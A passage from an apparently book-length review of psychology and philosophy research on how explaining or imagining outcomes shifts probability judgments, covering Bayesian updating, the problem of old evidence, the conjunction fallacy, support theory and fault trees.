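In most of these experiments, people finished explaining one outcome before hearing about a second. The first explanation may have an advantage because people see the second as a challenge to it, or as second best. Managers who use scenario planning try to avoid this by developing several possible futures before favouring any of them.

Litchfield and Fan compared the two approaches. In their first experiment, 204 students read about a manager responsible for about 100 burger restaurants, who complained that her employees stole food even though they knew about the security cameras. A third of the students gave one explanation. Another third gave an explanation, imagined that it was wrong, and gave a second one. The rest tried to develop two good explanations at the same time and later chose between them.

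Students who gave two explanations, whether together or in turn, were somewhat less willing to act without further information than those who gave one. Those who developed two together were more confident in the second explanation than those who produced them in turn, and no less confident in the first. But they also wanted to ask fewer questions about the case. Litchfield and Fan suggest that people with several good explanations may feel they don't need more information. Considering alternatives together could therefore help people judge each one more fairly but still leave them too satisfied with what they know.

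Students who gave their explanations in turn differed from the others in more than timing. They also had to imagine that the first explanation was wrong, which could be why they wanted to ask more questions. The students also weren't asked how likely any particular outcome was. Anderson's experiment is more relevant to judged probability, and people's final judgments there did not depend on whether they explained both relationships before seeing the data or explained the second one only afterwards.

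### Which account fits best

The evidence on second explanations favours simulation over a simple form of availability. Explaining two Norwood wins moved predictions away from Norwood, and explaining a Cubs victory moved them toward the Phillies. We would expect neither result if people just consulted the reasons they had most recently thought of. The effects of difficulty support the same conclusion, because people who run out of ideas seem to take this as a sign that the outcome is unlikely.

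But a second explanation could remove the effect of the first without reversing whatever caused it. The football study gives some support to the idea that the first explanation works through availability. Among students who had explained only one result, those who remembered more facts in favour of a team tended to predict that it would win (a correlation of 0.49). Among students who had explained two wins by the same team, the correlation was slightly negative. Perhaps people rely on what comes readily to mind until something makes them doubt it, and then think the question through. The first correlation could also arise because people remember facts that suit a prediction they have already made.

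The experiments were not designed to decide between simulation and Koehler's account, and they don't. Hirt and Markman think their results support Koehler's idea that a second explanation breaks the inertia of the first. Koehler's account better explains why people read new evidence in a biased way, as in the death penalty experiment, while simulation better explains why ease and difficulty matter so much. Both accounts could be true of the same person, since the woman who supposes that the café has closed still has to imagine how it happened.

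It is also unclear why people go on to consider a third or fourth possibility after explaining the second. Hirt and Markman acknowledge that people might have stopped once they had a good story for the Cubs. Perhaps the second story made them afraid of being wrong, in which case an incentive to be accurate might work without a second explanation, as it did in Schuette and Fazio's study. Hirt and Markman suggest testing this further by having people explain an Expos victory and then something plausible but unrelated, such as the New York Yankees winning a division in the other league. If this also lowered estimates for the Expos, then people can lose confidence in their first explanation without reconsidering the Expos' season.

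## When an explanation should raise a probability

Baseball followers who explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first gave the team a 69% chance, compared with 46% in the control group. Whether their higher estimate was a mistake depends on what they learned by explaining. Finding a plausible way for something to happen can be evidence that it will happen. As with other evidence, the likelihood ratio determines how much the odds should change.

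### What finding a mechanism is worth

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the old bridge in his town will close for repairs this year. He spends ten minutes looking for a way this could happen and realizes that a wet spring could wash away the soil around the piers. To update his odds, he needs to know how likely he would be to find a mechanism this plausible if the bridge were going to close, and how likely if it weren't.

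He has a good imagination, so suppose he would find one 95% of the time if the bridge were going to close and 90% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. His odds become 1.06 to 9, so his probability rises only from 10% to about 10.5%. The change is small because he would probably have found one even if the bridge were going to stay open.

An engineer also starts at 10%, but she accepts a mechanism only if it fits the bridge's inspection records. She would find one 60% of the time if the bridge were going to close and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 9 and her probability rises to 25%. She is less likely than the man to find a mechanism, but finding one is much stronger evidence that the bridge will close.

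Failing to find an explanation is also evidence. The man would fail 5% of the time if the bridge were going to close and 10% if it weren't, and the engineer would fail 40% and 80% of the time. Both likelihood ratios are one half, so a failed search should lower either person's estimate to about 5%. Across a thousand questions like this one, the man would raise his estimate slightly about 905 times and roughly halve it 95 times. The engineer would raise hers to 25% about 240 times and roughly halve it 760 times. For both of them, the average estimate must stay at 10%, because someone who expects a search to raise her estimate on average should raise it before she starts.

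So if people are almost sure to find an explanation, finding one can't justify a large rise in probability. The probability of an event after a successful search is at most its earlier probability divided by the chance that the search would succeed. If a baseball follower was 95% sure she could explain an Expos victory, doing so should have raised her probability from 46% to no more than about 48%. A rise to 69% would be justified only if her chance of success had been two thirds or less. But anyone who follows baseball should expect to be able to explain how a fairly good team might win.

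This calculation counts only whether a person found an explanation, but she also learns how good the explanation is. If the case for the Expos was much stronger than she expected, a bigger rise in her confidence could be reasonable. Perhaps most of the group had overlooked the same strength in the team, although they already knew the sport and had just read about all seven teams.

### Learning without new information

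Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give a simple example of a justified rise. An urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. The next ball is blue, and it is now reasonable to think that the chance of drawing blue was more than 50% all along. (If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, the new figure is 57%.)

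Nobody could get this result by explaining how the fifth ball might turn out to be blue. Everyone already knew that someone might happen to draw a blue ball, and thinking about how reveals nothing about the proportions in the urn.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who always updates her probabilities by the rules used above, is in this position about everything. Philosophers usually assume she is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what she believes. When she says there is a 10% chance the bridge will close, she has already taken into account every mechanism she could work out from what she knows, so explaining one of them gives her no reason to change her estimate.

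Real people can learn a lot by working out what follows from facts they already know. Suppose a woman knows the rent of a new café, the number of tables and the price of a coffee. When she tries to explain why the café might close, she does the arithmetic for the first time and finds that it would have to fill every table nine times a day to pay the rent. She had not known that her facts implied this, so she is right to think closure more likely than before.

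Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, thinks a theory of rational belief should allow for this kind of learning. He points out that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress.

Garber was trying to solve a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity partly by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is certain can't raise the probability of anything. But Einstein's confidence did seem to rise, and for a good reason.

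Garber's answer is that Einstein's new evidence was the discovery that his theory entailed the fact about Mercury. Garber therefore treats "this theory entails this fact" as a statement that a person can be unsure of, then discover to be true and use as evidence. The person's probabilities must follow one rule about such statements: if she is certain of the theory and certain that it entails the fact, she must be certain of the fact.

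In Garber's numerical example, a scientist gives a theory a 40% chance of being true, a 40% chance of entailing some known fact, and a 30% chance of both. When she discovers that the theory does entail the fact, her probability for the theory rises to 30/40, or 75%. Before the discovery, she thought the theory had a 75% chance of entailing the fact if it was true and only about a 17% chance if it was false. The discovery therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and multiplies her odds on the theory by that amount.

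Garber proves that a person can reason like this without contradicting herself, but not that everyone should end up more confident. If the scientist had thought there was a 16% chance that both were true, the discovery would have left the theory's probability at 40%. If she had thought the chance was 10%, the discovery would have lowered the theory's probability to 25%.

Garber also describes a case in which the discovery should add nothing. If someone builds a theory specifically to account for a fact, and knows from the start that it will, she learns nothing when it does. The explanations in the experiments on hypothetical outcomes were closer to this case than to Einstein's because, as Anderson and colleagues note, people construct such explanations selectively to fit the outcome. Still, someone who sets out to explain an outcome doesn't know in advance how hard it will be, and she may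 learn something by finding out.

A more recent paper, *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019), proposes that a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we already know. By that standard, explaining a psychiatric patient's suicide adds very little support if the same case history could just as easily have led the patient to join the Peace Corps.

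Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches like Garber's can't solve the problem of old evidence and that standard Bayesian theory already has a solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which allow a theory to explain a fact without entailing it, are either unsound or poorly motivated. These are objections to the way philosophers have represented logical learning, so it would be strange to conclude from them that the woman with the café learned nothing from her arithmetic.

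### Whether explaining a fact counts as evidence

Many philosophers go further and think a hypothesis deserves extra credence because it would explain what we observe. This view is part of what they call inference to the best explanation. *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* (Lange, 2023) quotes Darwin's argument that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts as well as natural selection does.

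Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, disagree. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They argue that once we know O, learning E should make no difference:

Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O)

Their main example is about smoking. In the version in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, a researcher studies a large random sample of people over 50. She finds that 30% were heavy smokers before the age of 50, but among those who later got lung cancer, 70% were. She then meets Joe, who is over 50 and wasn't in the sample. Going by the sample, she gives a 30% chance that Joe was a heavy smoker, and raises it to 70% when she learns that he has had lung cancer. Then someone tells her that if Joe did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober say she should stay at 70%, since that is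 how common heavy smoking is among people like Joe.

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes. If Fisher had been right, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but 70% would still be a good estimate of the chance that Joe had smoked. Whether smoking causes cancer matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give up cigarettes, but much less to someone estimating whether Joe smoked.

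McCain and Poston defend explanation in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* by arguing that it can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence comes in. They imagine an urn of a thousand balls, some blue and some red. Sally knows that these balls would explode if anyone stored unequal numbers of the two colours together, and Tom doesn't. They both see someone draw five blue balls and five red ones, so each gives a 50% chance that the next ball will be blue. After the balls go back in the urn, the next ten drawn are all blue. Tom should now expect blue, but Sally should stay at 50%, because she knows why the numbers must be equal.

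Roche and Sober (2014) reply in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that Sally's knowledge that unequal numbers would explode keeps her at 50%, and that it makes no further difference that this knowledge also explains the 50%. They seem to be right. But the example helps show what may go wrong in belief perseverance. A student who has thought of a reason why daring firefighters do better may hold her belief as firmly as Sally does, even though Sally knows that her mechanism is real and the student has only thought of one that might be.

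McCain and Poston also argue that the irrelevance of explanation in Joe's case doesn't carry over to cases without such statistics. They think explaining Mercury's orbit raised the probability of Einstein's theory. Roche and Sober answer that the logical relation between the theory and the orbit raised the probability. They accept that someone who isn't logically omniscient might learn about this relation by hearing that the theory explains the orbit. For ordinary people, then, the two sides differ little. Being told that a hypothesis would explain an observation can be a useful clue that the hypothesis predicts it, even if explaining has no evidential value of its own.

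*How Explanation Guides Confirmation* (Climenhaga 2016) gives the strongest reply to the smoking example. The researcher can apply her statistics to Joe only because she thinks smoking and cancer are connected, whether one causes the other or something else causes both. If the pattern in her sample were a fluke, Joe's cancer would not be evidence about whether he smoked, and her estimate should return to 30%. If she is 90% sure of a connection after hearing about Joe's cancer, her estimate should be 90% of 70 plus 10% of 30, which is 66%. If she then learns for certain that smoking causes cancer, she should raise it to 70%.

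Roche and Sober reply that two things can be reliably correlated without being connected. The price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries, so on a day when one is high, the other is likely to be high too, and this is not a fluke. They add that ruling out a fluke doesn't show that smoking is the cause, because Fisher's gene would support the same prediction about Joe. But they limit their claim to a wide range of realistic cases in which people have information about frequencies.

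Climenhaga's argument works when there is a real chance that the pattern is a fluke, as when a researcher has only twenty cases. With thousands of cases that chance is tiny, and Climenhaga accepts that knowing about the connection helps less as the data accumulate, so Roche and Sober are nearly right about samples that large.

Lange adds that even the researcher with thousands of cases relies on an assumption about explanation. The researcher assumes that the things that lead people in her sample to smoke, or not to, could also affect Joe. If she learned that Joe was an extraterrestrial from a distant galaxy, her figures would be useless, however large the sample. Roche and Sober can reply that this assumption is just more background knowledge. Lange agrees that it is background knowledge but denies that this makes explanation irrelevant, because the knowledge is about what could explain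 Joe's behaviour.

How much explaining a hypothetical outcome should raise someone's probability for it depends mainly on what she already knows about frequencies. Suppose a woman knows that 20% of new cafés in her region close within a year. That figure already includes cafés that closed because of high rent, so explaining how high rent could close a particular new café shouldn't raise her estimate above 20% unless its rent is unusually high. If she had no such figure, the same explanation could reasonably raise her estimate more. People in the experiments usually had no such figures, so they could learn something from a mechanism.

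Some Bayesians try to show why a good explanation supports a hypothesis. Tešić, Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Confirmation by Explanation*, describe conditions under which being the best explanation of the evidence makes a hypothesis significantly more probable. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, divide Bayes' rule into parts that correspond to qualities people value in an explanation. One part measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately, and another, which they call co-explanation, measures how well it predicts that the facts will occur together. A third part, the prior probability, includes simplicity.

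For example, suppose half the patients with a disease get both fever and low blood oxygen, and the other half get neither. The chance that a patient with this disease has both symptoms is 50%. Under a rival diagnosis that produces each symptom independently half the time, the chance is only 25%. Seeing both symptoms therefore favours the disease by a factor of two, because it links them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists may give such links too much weight compared with simplicity. A conspiracy theory can connect a dozen odd facts, but only by assuming many hidden connections, which make it improbable to begin with. Someone who writes an explanation for a psychologist could be misled in a similar way if she notices how well it fits the facts but forgets how much she had to assume.

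### Opposite beliefs from a coin toss

Anderson and colleagues accept that some of the students in their firefighter study may have had good reason to keep part of their belief after the debriefing. But random assignment had led the students to opposite beliefs, so at least one group must have moved away from the truth.

This symmetry argument is good evidence of error, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose one juror hears only the prosecution's evidence and another hears only the defence's, and all of it is true. They will probably reach opposite conclusions, and one of them will be wrong, although each has responded sensibly to what she heard. The students may have been in a similar position. Taking risks sometimes lets firefighters save people and sometimes kills them, so each group may have discovered half of the truth.

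The jurors would have less of an excuse if they knew that they had heard only one side and that a coin toss had decided which. The debriefing told the students something very similar. A student who took this seriously would ask how likely she was to find a convincing reason for whichever relationship she was given, even if it was false. If she was almost certain to find one, then finding it should hardly raise her confidence, as with the man with a good imagination in the bridge example. At least one student clearly didn't think this way, and told the experimenters that they would never persuade anybody of the opposite relationship.

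The same applies to real evidence that the students remembered. Suppose a student recalls an uncle who was a bold and successful firefighter. If the memory is accurate, she can count it as evidence, but she found it while looking for support for boldness. If the coin had landed the other way, she might have remembered a careful neighbour who was equally successful, so she should allow for contrary examples that she didn't look for.

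So the argument applies to individual students, but only some of them. A student who believed the debriefing, and whose only new reasons came from a one-sided search, should have returned most of the way to her original belief. A student who found an unexpectedly good reason could keep more of the change. The group averages don't show how many students found one.

A pattern across many topics is better evidence of a general bias than a difference between one pair of opposed groups. If explaining an outcome only taught people about it, they would often find it harder to explain than they expected and lower their estimates. Over a large and varied set of outcomes, these falls should balance the rises. But in the experiments with patients, elections and sports teams, people nearly always moved towards the outcome they had explained or imagined. The disease with unfamiliar symptoms is one of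 the few exceptions.

It isn't conclusive, because researchers tend to choose outcomes that are easy to explain. Participants who didn't know this might reasonably have taken the ease of explaining an outcome as evidence for it. To test whether people learn from explaining or only persuade themselves, an experimenter could draw several hundred outcomes at random from a long list of future events, ask people to explain them, and wait to see which ones happened. Learning would raise people's estimates for the events that happened and lower them for those that didn't, while self-persuasion would raise both about equally.

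### Beliefs that have lost their reasons

The symmetry argument assumes that people should give up a belief once it has lost its support, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman questioned this. Under what he calls the foundations theory, a person should keep a belief only as long as she has reasons for it. Under the coherence theory, which he prefers, she may keep it until she has a positive reason to give it up.

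Harman objects to the foundations theory because people forget their reasons. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia probably can't say where she learned it, and the same is true of most of what she knows. It would be absurd for her to give up all these beliefs. But if she may keep a belief without having reasons for it, perhaps the students could reasonably keep theirs after the debriefing.

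*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that perseverance is irrational even if the coherence theory is correct, because a debriefing both removes someone's reason for a belief and, by showing her that her evidence was false, gives her a reason to drop it. Someone who has merely forgotten where she learned about Canberra has no such reason to give up her belief.

This is convincing when a person can trace her belief to the false evidence. A woman who has just learned that her high score on the suicide-note task was random knows why she thought she was good at it. It is less convincing a year later, when she may remember only that she is good at judging people. On Harman's view, she could then reasonably keep the belief, even though it began with a made-up score.

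The firefighter students are a harder case, because they thought their beliefs rested on general facts about firefighting, which the debriefing had not disputed. But they knew they had come up with their reasons while studying material chosen for them by a coin toss. That is a positive reason for doubt, even on the coherence theory, though it more clearly supports reducing confidence than abandoning the belief.

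Bayes' rule gives similar answers in these cases. Most of what people firmly remember about capital cities is true, so a firm memory is evidence even when its source is forgotten. A memory that comes from a false score doesn't provide that evidence, but the person who has forgotten the score can't tell these two kinds of memory apart, so her mistake is reasonable.

### When a retracted claim should still count

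A person should sometimes keep giving weight to a claim after hearing it retracted. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019) presents a Bayesian model of this. Her belief should depend on how reliable she thinks the sources of the claim and the retraction are, and on whether those sources are independent of each other.

Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that carelessness caused a warehouse fire. A newspaper then reports that it did, and she thinks such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. The company that owns the warehouse then denies it. Companies often deny such things whether or not they are true, so she thinks the denial is only twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Her odds fall to 2:4, or about 33%. After hearing both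 the claim and its denial, she is right to be more suspicious of the company than she was at the start.

In their experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that ordinary people intuitively accept the assumptions that make continued influence rational. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) extended this work by looking at individual participants. Many accepted the assumptions, but very few could do the complicated calculation that the model requires. People may therefore be right to keep some belief in a retracted claim but misjudge how much to keep.

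The model fits news stories better than laboratory debriefings. In a debriefing, the person who supplied the evidence admits to having made it up, and usually has no reason to lie about that. A participant might still suspect a second deception. The woman who went from 20% to 50% after reading the firefighters' case histories came down only to 40% after the debriefing. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the histories were genuine, her estimate should be 23%. To justify 40% by this suspicion alone, she would have to think there was a two in three chance that the experimenter was lying about having invented them. The students in the real experiments didn't express any such suspicion.

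## Experiments with explanations and scenarios supplied by someone else

Most people who come across an explanation of a possible future read it in a newspaper or report, or hear it from someone who already believes it. But in most of the experiments described so far, participants had to produce the explanation themselves. Someone who only reads an explanation does less work and may remember less of it. But a reader gets a polished version, doesn't have to struggle for ideas, and may reasonably treat the writer as a source of information.

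Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggest that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. In their example, leading genetic engineering researchers in the 1970s told the public about the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it as increasingly frightening scenarios got wider publicity. This is only an anecdote, and the public may reasonably have assumed that scientists wouldn't raise such a worry without cause.

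### Writing an explanation and reading one

In *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, Davies (1997) asked some people to write explanations of how an event had turned out and gave others explanations to read. When Davies then discredited the outcome, the writers continued to believe in it significantly more than the readers did. There was no such difference when Davies did not discredit the outcome.

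The provided explanations might simply have been worse. So in a second experiment Davies used better ones, which people rated above the explanations that participants wrote, and the writers still kept more of their belief. (This makes it more likely that the implausible figure for this experiment in Chan and Albarracín's list is a coding error.)

A third experiment gave the same result with hypothetical outcomes, making it the closest of the three to scenarios about the future. Davies also found that people thought of fewer reasons against an outcome after writing an explanation than after reading one. One possible cause is that recalling some reasons makes it harder to recall others, and people may recall their own reasons more readily than a stranger's.

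Experiments in which people write explanations therefore probably overstate how much the same explanations would raise a reader's confidence, though outcomes that are hard to explain may be an exception. A baseball follower who tries to explain why the Florida Marlins might win their division will probably struggle, and may take the struggle as a sign that they won't. The same person could read a good sports journalist's fluent explanation without that struggle. Similarly, long lists of arguments were more persuasive than short ones only to people who hadn't had to write them.

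Reading an explanation can also have a larger effect than producing one, when the explanation is authoritative. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Maguire and others about surprising events, such as a person oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm found the oversleeping less surprising than people who had to think of their own explanation. This doesn't contradict Davies, because the readers knew why the person had overslept and the others could only guess. A scenario about the future is more like a guess, even when it is written confidently.

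### Explanations and the people who give them

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, asked 130 people how confident they were in five claims about history, public health and social policy. One claim was that quarantines ended the Black Death. About half the participants also read short explanations, in this case that people stayed away from infected individuals, rats and fleas, and that the rich fled to the country. Average confidence was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them, and it was higher with explanations for all five claims.

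Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would have the same effect. That is a modest change, and some of it may be justified, since a reader might not have known how people behaved during the plague. But the paragraph mostly describes what a quarantine involves. It would have been almost as easy to write if quarantines had achieved very little, so it should be treated as weak evidence.

In a second experiment, 52 people read the same claims as conversations. In one, a character called Dave made a claim about the Black Death to a colleague, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised average confidence in the claims from 51% to 61.7%, and average ratings of the speaker's reliability from 45% to 58.4%. Once Tešić and Hahn took the reliability ratings into account, explanations had no clear separate effect on confidence. Perhaps explanations made people more confident in the claims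 by making the speakers seem more reliable.

The ratings can't settle that, because people gave both at the same time, and someone who finds a claim convincing may think better of the speaker. So in later experiments Tešić and Hahn varied the speaker's reliability themselves. Both reliability and explanation affected confidence, and an explanation made more difference when the speaker was unreliable. This makes sense, since people mostly believe an expert either way. But the effect doesn't require trust in a particular speaker, because confidence rose by the same 11 points in the first experiment, which had no speaker.

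It is often reasonable to trust people more when they can explain what they say, because people who understand a subject can usually explain it and many others can't. The more easily an ignorant or dishonest person could have given the same explanation, the less trust it should add. For example, a good salesman can explain why almost any car is a bargain, so his explanation is little reason to believe that a particular car is one.

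Much science reporting also includes explanations. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Some read the real result and some read its opposite, and an explanation made the result they read seem more obvious. Munnich and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. They expected people who read a finding with an explanation to be less surprised by it and more confident that it would hold up if someone repeated the study. They found little evidence of either effect.

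Two features of the design make these null results less informative. People in the comparison group did not know the finding, but they still had to explain why the study might have turned out that way, so every group had an explanation of some kind. Everyone also had to explain the opposite result before giving any ratings. Munnich and colleagues suspect that this second task removed the bias, which would fit the earlier research on counterexplanation. Hardly anyone who reads about a study in a newspaper does this, so the null results may not apply to ordinary readers.

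### Adding steps to a story

A scenario usually has several steps, and each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less probable. According to the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the probability would be only about 53%.

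The 26% is the probability of one route to the outcome, and there may be others. If there were four independent routes, each with a 26% chance, the chance that at least one would lead to the outcome would be about 70%. So multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can show that the scenario is probably wrong somewhere, but not that its outcome is improbable.

People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone, which is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman reported a test on 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries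 would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating the average.)

The suspension happens whenever both events happen, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Students at the University of British Columbia made the same mistake about floods. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

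No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland could have learned from the longer question of a believable way for relations to break down. In that case, the first group may have lacked imagination, and the second group's estimate may even have been the better one. The comparison shows only that the two averages can't both be right. The difference was also fairly small on the response scale, where the next answer above 0.1% was 0.5%.

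This defence doesn't work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. Age is a plausible cause of heart attacks, which apparently made the combination seem common.

Small changes to the question prevented many of these mistakes. When students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, the share who made the error fell to 31%. It fell to 25% when they instead estimated how many of 100 men had each characteristic, and to 11% with both changes. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many biases of this kind disappear when people think in frequencies, as most of the error did in this problem.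 But a survey includes a real number of men, while 1983 would happen only once, so a forecaster who imagined a hundred versions of that year would have to make up how many included an invasion.

### Which details make a story more convincing

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students read about a mild, secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. They ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation by probability, including that he was a drug addict and that he had killed an employee. For half the students, the last of these included a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. The share of students who thought the killing more likely than drug addiction was 23% without the motive and 50% with it, even though the version without a motive covers killing the employee for any reason.

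Tversky and Kahneman say that a motive or cause tends to have this effect when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely, and isn't something people would have thought of anyway. Adding a sharp rise in oil prices to a forecast of a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a smaller effect on the Istanbul forecasters, raising their average estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the third condition wasn't met, because people who imagine such a fall in consumption immediately think of prices.

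Other kinds of detail may add little. Earlier research suggested that people prefer scientific explanations that include irrelevant material from a more basic science, such as chemistry jargon in an explanation of something biological. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce this effect in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought or changing over time. Liking an explanation is not the same as believing it, but the result is a reason to doubt that just any technical detail makes a story more convincing.

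Extra causes can also make an explanation less attractive. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose the single disease, and many of them said it was more likely.

Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the results from Istanbul, where a longer story appeared more probable. The students saw the simple explanation next to the complicated one, and the two diseases together explained nothing that the single disease didn't. In Istanbul, the invasion of Poland gave a reason for an event that otherwise had none. People who read a scenario without a simpler one to compare it with may not notice how much it assumes.

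Tversky and Kahneman see two dangers in using scenarios to estimate probabilities. One is the conjunction fallacy. The other is that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a careful plan's failure can be just as probable as its success but harder to turn into a story, because the plan succeeds in one way and can fail in dozens, none of which looks very likely alone. Tversky and Kahneman still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible.

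### Listing the ways something can happen

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence for it as a person sees it. The judged probability that A is true and not B is then

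P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each.

For example, suppose a commuter's support for "the train will be late" is 2 and for "the train will be on time" is 6. She gives lateness a probability of 2/8, or 25%. Then someone asks her about the chance that the train will be late because of a signal failure, a missing driver, bad weather or anything else. This description covers the same cases, but it reminds her of causes she had overlooked and makes others more prominent. If her support for it is 3, her answer rises to 3/9, or about 33%. Tversky and Koehler call listing the causes in this way "unpacking". Unpacking the alternative, by listing reasons why the train might be on time, would lower her estimate of the chance that it will be late.

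The unpacked description is as probable as "late", because its list of causes ends with "anything else". A scenario like the one about Poland names one cause and leaves out the others, so it is usually less probable than the outcome alone. But the same psychology could make both seem more likely, and it could also contribute to the explanation effect, since someone who explains an outcome is partly unpacking it.

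In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 doctors at Stanford. They told the doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and they gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list.

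All these doctors knew their probabilities should add up to 100%, so making the numbers add up doesn't protect a person from this effect. How people divide the 100% still depends on which possibilities somebody chose to name.

In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man in hospital with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes would happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

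Asking people about an outcome doesn't always make them overestimate it. When medical students judged the same case, half of them gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying there, which adds up to 99%. With only two outcomes, asking about one also brings the other to mind. When people are asked about one of four outcomes, the other three are left unspecified, and people give them too little weight.

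*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the probabilities people gave to two opposite outcomes added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. This is a problem for the exact formula, but not for the simpler point that people neglect possibilities nobody has mentioned.

Participants might also take a question as a hint that the outcome is worth considering, as they might when a psychologist asks them to explain a patient's suicide. Redelmeier and colleagues answer that the doctors in Tel Aviv knew other doctors were judging different outcomes. They add that unpacking has had the same effect in non-medical problems where people knew the outcome they were judging had been picked at random, which is close to the test of drawing the event out of a hat. This is good evidence that naming a possibility can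 make people judge it more probable without a hint from the experimenter, although these people did not have to explain anything.

### Causes that the list leaves out

A list of causes also influences people through what it omits. Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that sort possible failures into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people judge such a diagram when parts of it are missing.

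The full tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have counted those kinds of failure under "all other problems", making its share 46.8%, compared with 7.8% in the full tree. They gave it only 14.0% and assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Their estimate for the battery, for example, was 43.2%, compared with 26.4% in the full tree.

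A second pruned tree, which left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, gave a similar result. People put "all other problems" at 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%. Slovic and colleagues summarise this as "out of sight, out of mind". They also report a later study in which people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start, as support theory predicts.

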